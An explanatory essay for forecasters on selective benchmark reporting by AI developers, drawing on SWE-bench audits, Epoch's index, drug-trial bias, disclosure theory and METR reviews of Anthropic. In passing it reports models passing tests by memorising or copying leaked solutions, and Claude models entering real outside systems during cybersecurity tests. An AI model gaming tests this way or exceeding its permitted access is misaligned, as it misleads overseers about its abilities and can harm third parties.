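The broadest data on these choices come from Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They recorded every test that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025, and found 231 different tests. For 146 of them (63.2%), only one developer reported a score, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release.

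That leaves 57 tests that appeared in more than one release but were used by only one developer. Forecasters can use these to follow that developer's progress, but not to compare it with anyone else's. Even the most common test, a set of mathematics competition problems named AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A forecaster who tracks "reasoning" scores across announcements may therefore be comparing scores from different tests or counting a programming test twice.

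Developers had helped create 36 of the tests on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI alone had created 10. A company that writes a test can choose tasks that suit its model, but it doesn't always benefit. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, but Anthropic's models held the top score for most of the test's history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

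Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use tests as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. The data fit that conclusion, but also fit more innocent explanations. More than a quarter of the tests came out during 2025, so some had little time to appear in a second release. The releases also included models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests from a chatbot.

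The study covers a single year, so it can't show which tests companies had dropped since 2024 or whether the fragmentation is getting worse. It also covers only announcements, and a score missing from an announcement may be in the model card, a longer technical document that companies often publish alongside it. Most importantly for a forecaster, nobody outside the companies knows the scores they didn't publish anywhere, so the study can't show that those were worse than the published ones.

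### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Companies often have good reasons to change tests. When every leading model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data, and researchers find mistakes in the answer keys. Measuring new abilities, such as working for hours on a computer, requires new tests.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, a year and a half after creating it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, faulty grading and leaked solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test was responsible. It chose 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one.

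The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. Most often, the hidden tests that grade the model's code required a detail that wasn't in the problem description. One problem's tests called a new function by a specific name, so a correct solution failed unless the model happened to choose the same name.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole test. A model that solved all the other problems would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. A forecaster who saw the slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% could easily have concluded that progress in coding had slowed, when the test had few fair problems left for models to solve.

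But 83.6% isn't a firm ceiling, because models can pass a faulty problem if they have memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included the detail missing from the problem and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how many points memorization adds to a score, so forecasters can't correct the old results.

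OpenAI also had a motive to drop the test, since a rival had usually led it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that a contaminated test can make competitors look better than they are. Companies don't usually drop a test just because it has faults. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's mentions in 2025 came after that report.

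Still, SWE-bench Verified has real faults, and OpenAI had sound reasons to stop using it, even if it also benefited in other ways. The benchmark's coding problems are public, so anyone can read a description and check whether the hidden tests match it.

OpenAI's choice of replacement was much worse. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, and said it suffered less from leaks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was lenient grading, where tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. In one task, the hidden tests contained a bug copied from the original project, so a correct solution would fail.

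OpenAI later audited the test and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its report on the audit, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would have scored about 70%, so about 10 points or more of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks, where a pass is poor evidence of skill.

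Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June, because some models had copied the solution from the project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that replacing it with a test called DeepSWE raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, with no change to the model. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

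Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. So when OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, this was again a test on which it did worse than its rivals. But Artificial Analysis, which had no model of its own, had already made the same decision. That is good evidence that the switch was justified, even though it also suited OpenAI.

### Judging a switch without knowing the motive

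Forecasters can rarely find out why a company changed its tests, but they can look for signs that the change was justified:

- The company announces the change and gives a reason that outsiders can check. A test that disappears without comment deserves more suspicion.
- Some models have results on both the old test and the new one. Forecasters can then estimate what a score on one is worth on the other.
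- Other people continue the old series, so that a weak result would still come out.
- The company gives up a test on which it was winning. This is stronger evidence than the others, because the company loses something by switching.

OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified does well on the first three. The company published its audit, and it had been reporting SWE-bench Pro scores for some months beforehand, so some overlap is likely. Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified, though it now labels the test "Flawed". In March 2026, METR used Epoch's results to study whether software maintainers would accept code that had passed the test.

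Scores in a series can still stop being comparable when an outsider continues it. On 12 February 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold for the test, and scores improved significantly. Epoch re-evaluated key models and now shows only the new results by default, but a forecaster who had copied its January scores and added March ones would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

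The best reported score also becomes harder to interpret when a leading company stops publishing its results. The score then covers only the companies that still report, so it may stay flat while the missing company's models improve.

### How Epoch's index joins tests into one scale

If enough models have taken both an old test and a new one, statisticians can put the two on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for 264 models. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

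score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of 60 percentage points can therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

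Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130, and both it and a new test have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on the old test has a capability of 140. If the same model scores 27% on the new test, the new test's difficulty must be 150. A later model that takes only the new test and scores 50% then has a capability of 150, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the old test. Forecasters can compare the two models even though the second never took the old test.

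Real scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives an uncertainty range for every other model.

The index also has rules for tests that change. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version at 43%. It rescales scores on that version so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%, and treats the corrected version as a separate test. If a model has scores on both versions, only its score on the corrected version counts.

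With this method, a company gains little by replacing a hard test with an easy one, because a high score on an easy test barely raises the estimated capability. It can still gain by reporting only the kinds of test its model is unusually good at. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If Anthropic published only coding scores and nobody else tested its models, the index would rate them too highly. Epoch limits this problem by running many tests itself and using outside leaderboards.

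A single number also can't represent every mix of abilities. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale can't rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other.

### Epoch's check for gaming

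Ho and colleagues also tested whether models look better on the tests that companies care about. Google DeepMind, one of the companies examined, funded the work and employs two of the five researchers.

The researchers counted a test as "optimized-for" if any of eight AI labs had ever reported a score on it. Tests that no lab reports tend to be newer and harder, so they kept only tests from 2024 or later. That left 9 tests that labs had reported, which they compared with 10 that labs hadn't. They estimated each model's capability once from each group, and put one test in both groups to keep the two estimates on the same scale. Then they repeated the comparison with different shared tests.

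Measured capability was 0.12 units higher, on average, on the tests that labs report. The paper uses an earlier scale, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. It describes the gap as a sixth of a year's progress, but at that rate the gap is slightly over a fifth, or 2.6 months. A sixth fits better with the faster rate of 0.69 units a year that the researchers measured from spring 2024 onwards.

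The gap was not statistically significant. The researchers compared it with the gaps they got by dividing the tests into two groups at random, and the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the shared test, with an average of 0.22. But with so few tests, this check could easily miss a moderate bias. If the random gaps are roughly normally distributed, the real gap would have had to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. The check would almost certainly have detected a bias equal to a year of progress.

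The check can detect whether models generally do better on tests that labs report, but not whether this is because labs train for those tests or because they choose tests that suit their models. It also can't show whether a particular company hid its weak results, because a test counts as "optimized-for" even if only one of the eight labs reported it. Most scores on recent tests come from Epoch or outside leaderboards, so the check can't reveal much about scores that companies inflated in their own runs. And if labs have trained their models to be good at tests in general, scores on both groups of tests would be too high by a similar amount, and the check would find little difference between them.

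An error of 0.12 units is small for a forecast over several years, and it distorts the trend only if it grows. It matters more for predicting which company will lead, because the ten best models in the same paper were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

### What medicine learned from drug registries

Medical researchers have measured selective reporting much more directly, because American drug companies must register every trial they intend to use in seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA therefore has the results of trials that never appear in a journal. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that companies have less room to adjust the analyses they submit to the FDA.

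In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what the companies had published. The counts in the table are theirs, as reported in *Reporting bias in medical research*.

| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
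| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51% of the full set positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did.

To undo a 32% exaggeration, a reader would have to cut the published effect by 24%. But *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the right cut ranged from 10% for fluoxetine to 41% for nefazodone. The average cut would have been badly wrong for some drugs, even though they all treat the same illness and went through the same regulator.

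*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* extended the comparison to 105 trials and found a problem beyond unpublished trials. In ten of the trials that the FDA had not considered positive, the published article reached a positive result by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. This is the medical equivalent of redefining a measure, and readers couldn't have detected it without the FDA's records.

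The COMPare project looked for such changes in five leading medical journals. Its researchers compared the outcomes that each trial had promised to measure with those in the published article. Across 67 trials, the articles left out 354 promised outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. That is an average of more than five of each per trial, though the count includes minor outcomes as well as important ones. The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 misreported trials (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*).

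Reviewers have also compared trials by who paid for them. Cochrane, an organisation that combines medical studies, reviewed 48 papers on the subject. It found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product worked and less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that Cochrane's 2017 update, which included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, reached similar conclusions.

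A more recent comparison, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Some of that difference may have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

Forecasters shouldn't apply the 32% or any other discount from medicine to AI scores, partly because AI companies have no equivalent of the FDA's records. They don't register their tests in advance, so nobody can count the results they leave out, and the bias could be larger or smaller than in medicine.

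Missing results also do less damage in AI than in drug research once a model is on sale, because Epoch or Artificial Analysis can run a test that the company skipped, often for a few thousand dollars or less. Nobody can cheaply repeat an unpublished drug trial with hundreds of patients. Outside testing doesn't help with company-only figures, which are much more like unpublished drug trials.

Changing the measure is also easier to justify in AI testing than in drug trials. A drug trial is designed to answer a fixed question, and researchers who change the main outcome after seeing the data usually have no good excuse. AI tests become too easy for new models within a few years, and a company that never changed its tests would soon be reporting scores near 100%, from which forecasters would learn nothing.

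Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish audits of its tasks, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. These would help readers judge the published scores, but they wouldn't reveal tests that a company ran and didn't report. Forecasters can recover some of that information by listing the tests in each company's announcements. When a test disappears from the announcements, they can look for its score in the model card or in an outsider's results before updating on the tests that replaced it.

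## Why companies publish some results and withhold others

When a company stops reporting a test that nobody else can run, a forecaster has to decide what to infer from the missing result. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mostly with firms selling goods or shares in mind. A forecaster can apply their reasoning to AI companies after checking which of its assumptions hold.

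### Why hiding a bad result can fail

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that a firm may gain nothing by hiding a bad result. Suppose each of many firms has a test result between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and customers pay for a product according to how good they expect it to be. If customers assume that silent firms are average, they value those firms' products at 0.5, so every firm with a result above 0.5 does better by publishing. The firms that stay silent now average 0.25. Once customers realise this, firms above 0.25 publish too, and the average of the silent firms falls to 0.125. This "unravelling" continues until all but the worst firms have published.

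The argument needs five premises:

- The firm has a result, and outsiders know that it has one.
- Outsiders can verify a published result, so the firm can stay silent but can't lie.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- The firm always wants outsiders to think that its result is higher.
- Outsiders understand the firm's motives and draw the right conclusion from silence.

A well-known benchmark that costs little to run comes close to meeting the first three premises. A leading lab has almost certainly run it, and outsiders can catch a false score once the model is on sale. Figures that only the company can check don't meet the verification premise, because a firm with a bad result could publish a false one.

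### Firms that may have nothing to publish

Outsiders may treat a firm's silence as a sign of a poor result, which pushes all but the worst firms to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this process, called unravelling, stops early if outsiders don't know whether a firm has a result. Some silent firms never ran the test and are of average quality overall, and outsiders can't tell them apart from firms withholding a poor result.

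Suppose that a firm has a result with probability *p*, and hides it if it is below a threshold *t*. Silent firms without a result have an average quality of 0.5, and those hiding one have an average of *t*/2. The average quality of all silent firms is therefore

[(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A firm whose result is exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this average has to equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives

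*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that the firm has a result | It hides results below | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result | Average published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 5% | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.55 |

When a company doesn't report a model's score, the best estimate of that score is the threshold above which the company would have published it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new model's score on a coding test could be anything from 60% to 80%, and the company doesn't report one. The forecaster should lower the estimate from 70% to about 65% if there is a 90% chance that the company ran the test, but only to about 68% if the chance is 50%.

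Forecasters have to judge *p* for themselves. It is close to 1 if the company reported the test for its last few models and reports similar tests for the new one. It is much lower if the test is obscure or expensive to run.

Companies sometimes omit a result because they don't know about it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR. The July omission was therefore not proof of concealment. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

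### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling also stops if publishing is costly, even when everyone knows that the firm has a result. The firm might have to spend money preparing the figures, or it might be harmed if rivals learn something useful from them.

In the same example, suppose publishing costs a firm *c*. If firms hide every result below *t*, silent firms average *t*/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, firms hide results below 0.2, and outsiders should value a silent firm at 0.1. With a cost of 0.5 or more, no firm publishes, so silence carries no information about quality.

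A forecaster who knows that a lab is withholding a result may still have little reason to think the result is bad, especially if publishing it would reveal how the lab trains its models. A score on a public science test gives rivals almost nothing they could use, so secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, the receiver, but couldn't show a false number. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. If both reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would show every number from 2 to 5, and receivers who saw nothing would guess 1.

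In practice, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. How much they hid depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback, so senders were right to think that hiding a low number would benefit them.

Even a minority of trusting customers can lead firms to withhold weak results. Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone knows that every firm has one, but a share *n* of customers still treats silent firms as average. Firms then hide results below *n*/(1 + *n*). If half of the customers are trusting, firms hide the bottom third of results. A careful reader should then value a silent firm at about 0.17, while trusting customers value it at 0.5.

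A laboratory game with five possible numbers is much simpler than an AI launch, and experienced forecasters may be more suspicious than the game's receivers were. But forecasters rarely get the feedback that the receivers needed. They learn how bad a missing score was only if Epoch AI or another outsider runs the test later, which almost never happens for company-only figures.

### When selection helps the reader

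Companies also publish selected results, such as the best of several runs. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), by Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, shows that a selected result can be at least as informative as a random one.

Suppose the chance error in a score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten independent scores is nearly always too high, by about 3.1 points on average, but its error has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. A reader who knows that the company picked the best of ten can subtract 3.1 points and get a better estimate than a single run would give.

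Whether selection helps or hurts depends on how the errors are distributed. Di Tillio and colleagues use the "reverse hazard rate", which is the probability density at a given value divided by the probability of getting a lower value. When noise simply adds to or subtracts from a score, selection helps if the logarithm of this rate is concave and hurts if it is convex. Roughly, selection helps when large lucky errors are very rare, as with normally distributed errors. It hurts when they are more common, because the highest score then depends on one or two extreme results. A model that occasionally finds a leaked answer key might produce scores like that.

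Forecasters also have to know how many results the company chose from. If the company was equally likely to have tried one variant or 27, the right correction could be 0 or 4 points. The forecaster's remaining uncertainty would then have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, which is larger than for a single honest run. This supports Yang and Chen's proposal that leaderboards should ask companies how many variants they tested.

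### When a company prefers a lower number

The models so far are based on the assumption that companies want to look as capable as possible. A company may not want this when a strong result would help rivals or attract regulators.

Suppose every firm has a result, but publishing one above 0.8 lowers the firm's payoff by 0.6, perhaps because it triggers strict regulation. Firms with results above 0.8 or below about 0.43 then stay silent. Nearly a third of the silent firms have the best results in the market, so a forecaster who always took silence as bad news would badly underestimate them.

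METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, because details of a faster training method would help a rival more than a benchmark score would. But a company with embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, so readers can't infer from it which way the redacted evidence points.

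AI companies' safety policies create a different motive, because they set capability thresholds that call for more caution. A company whose estimate is just below a threshold has a reason not to raise the estimate, and it may also have written the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Such a change can be sensible, but forecasters should check whether a model reported as below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

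Companies also keep whole models private. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses possible reasons for withholding it, including the risk of speeding up other developers. Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, so the best public scores understated the abilities of the company's best model by only a little, but forecasters can't assume the gap will always be so small.

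Forecasters can easily overestimate these motives. Labs published high scores on Cybench, the hacking test, although many forecasters had expected them to hold back. The labs apparently decided that a high score was worth the scrutiny. Secrecy better explains missing figures about internal research than missing scores on a test that every rival reports.

### What a false statement can cost

Disclosure models usually rule out lying. In reality the law only makes it expensive, and the expense depends on where a company makes the statement. These are the main US rules:

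| Where the statement appears | Who can act | What they must show | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post or advertisement | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rivals | The claim was misleading and mattered to customers | An order to stop; damages if a rival wins in court |
| Registration statement for a share offering | Investors, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A material misstatement; investors suing the company needn't prove intent | Compensation for investors, SEC penalties, prison for wilful lies |
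| Statement to a federal agency | Justice Department | A knowing and wilful lie about something material | A fine and up to five years in prison |

The boundaries in the table are approximate. Investors who relied on a blog post can sue over it, but they have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading lab.

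Workado, a company selling software that detects AI-written text, advertised 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found the software was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than guessing. The FTC ordered the company to stop making claims it couldn't support, but imposed no fine. Regulators pick out the worst cases, so the 45-point gap doesn't show how much companies usually exaggerate, but the case does show that a company may face little penalty for advertising a false figure.

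The SEC uses the term "AI washing" for false claims about using AI. Its first two cases, in March 2024, ended with penalties of $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions, both investment advisers. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when most orders needed a person's help. The SEC did not fine Presto.

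Executives can also face criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. He had told them that AI completed purchases without human help, but prosecutors said the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work. Nate was a private company, so the risk of prosecution for misleading investors isn't limited to executives of publicly traded companies.

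All of these cases involved crude falsehoods, rather than the favourable prompts, generous numbers of attempts and flattering choices of tests that are the main ways AI labs' scores mislead. The law is also much more lenient about omissions than about false statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth, where the missing fact makes a published statement misleading. Companies face more liability for omissions from a registration statement, but only if the law requires the missing fact or readers need it to avoid being misled.

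A forecaster should therefore give a specific factual claim more weight in a securities filing than in a launch post. This now matters for frontier labs because, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes, Anthropic has filed to sell shares, and the filing includes figures on how much of the company's code Claude writes. Legal liability doesn't make such a figure a good measure of progress. It also constrains estimates less than counts, because a company is usually safe if it sincerely believes its estimate and doesn't mislead readers about the basis for it.

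The FTC has begun to put more pressure on the labs' ordinary public statements. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The investigations aren't evidence that either company deceived anyone. They probably make false claims riskier, but they also give lawyers a reason to cut true ones. If so, the claims that labs still publish would become more reliable, but forecasters could infer less from a missing result.

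### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report let readers compare the company's public account with the judgement of outsiders who saw more than the public did. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

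In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

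The private material changed the reasons for believing the risk was low, but not the verdict itself. Limited capability can't keep the risk low for long if models keep improving, so a forecast for a year or two ahead depends much more on the monitoring, in which METR's confidence fell.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to its comments but kept all their conclusions. A critical review that the company could have vetoed is fairly credible. But the right to veto also creates Dye's problem, because readers who see no review can't tell whether the company blocked one or nobody wrote one.

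METR changed its view of a different claim after getting much wider access. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

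The public sentence accurately gave Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, so a reader would reasonably have given a factor above 2 much less probability than the company did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecaster relying on the public version would have erred towards expecting slower progress, whereas the usual worry is that company figures make progress look faster than it is.

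For these later reviews, METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This helps readers because they no longer have to guess whether hidden evidence exists, as in Dye's model. They can instead judge whether the company's claim that publishing would do harm is believable, as in Verrecchia's. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

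METR's access to Anthropic's internal information has grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that from October 2026 six METR staff had nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Removing the veto makes it easier to interpret future cases where METR publishes nothing.

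METR still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, which gives it some reason to avoid conflict with the company. During the research assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models. Its agreement with a company figure is therefore weaker evidence than an independent rerun, but much stronger than the company's claim alone.

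## Claims that machines match humans at speech recognition and translation

METR could read Anthropic's records but couldn't repeat the measurements behind them. Outsiders have been able to go further in speech recognition and translation, where companies have claimed that their systems match people. Such a claim depends on a *human baseline*, the human performance that the company compares its system with. Even if the company measures its system perfectly, it will reach the wrong conclusion if it picks careless people or gives them a harder task than usual.

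### How Microsoft and IBM measured human transcribers

Speech researchers grade a transcript by its *word error rate*. They line it up with a carefully made reference transcript and count the substituted words (*S*), the deleted words (*D*) and the inserted words (*I*). If the reference has *N* words,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose a speaker says "I think it was a good film" and the transcript reads "think it is a good film now". The transcript omits "I", replaces "was" with "is" and adds "now". That makes three errors for seven spoken words, an error rate of 43%. The measure gives every word the same weight, so writing "is" for "was" counts as much as getting a name wrong.

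Microsoft made the best-known claim of parity in speech recognition. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested the company's system on a public set of American telephone calls from 2000. In the Switchboard part, where strangers discuss an assigned topic, the system's error rate was 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. In the CallHome part, where friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, the system's rate was 11.0%, against 11.3% for the transcribers. Each part has about 21,500 words, so the system made about 21 fewer errors on Switchboard and 65 fewer on CallHome. In a follow-up from the same project, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) report that the differences were not statistically significant.

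Researchers had long quoted 4% as the human error rate, but Microsoft traced that number to a "personal communication" with no supporting data. It therefore made its own measurement by adding the recordings to the weekly batch it sent to a commercial transcription firm. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it, and neither knew the work was part of an experiment. They heard the same short, separate segments as the system, so they couldn't use the rest of the conversation to work out an unclear word.

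This measured routine professional work well, but not how well people can transcribe when they try. Saon, Kurata and colleagues thought the 5.9% error rate looked high and arranged a second measurement for IBM, which they reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). IBM's transcription firm, which knew about the experiment, picked three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. They spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a senior colleague then spent about two more hours checking the transcript.

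| Transcript | Switchboard error rate (%) | CallHome error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription firm | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1, 5.6 | 8.7, 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3, 5.1 | 6.9, 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7, 5.2 | 8.0, 7.6 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

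IBM's headline human error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, came from transcriber 2 after checking. They also contain a selection effect, because IBM chose the best of the three transcribers after scoring them on the test. The three averaged 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome after checking, and 5.7% and 7.9% before.

On Switchboard, then, Microsoft's system was about level with one skilled person working alone and slightly worse than a skilled person with a checker. Whether it had reached parity depends on how much effort one expects from the humans. But on CallHome, even the worst human transcript in IBM's experiment had an error rate of 8.7%, more than two points below the system's, so the parity claim there depended entirely on Microsoft's choice of human baseline.

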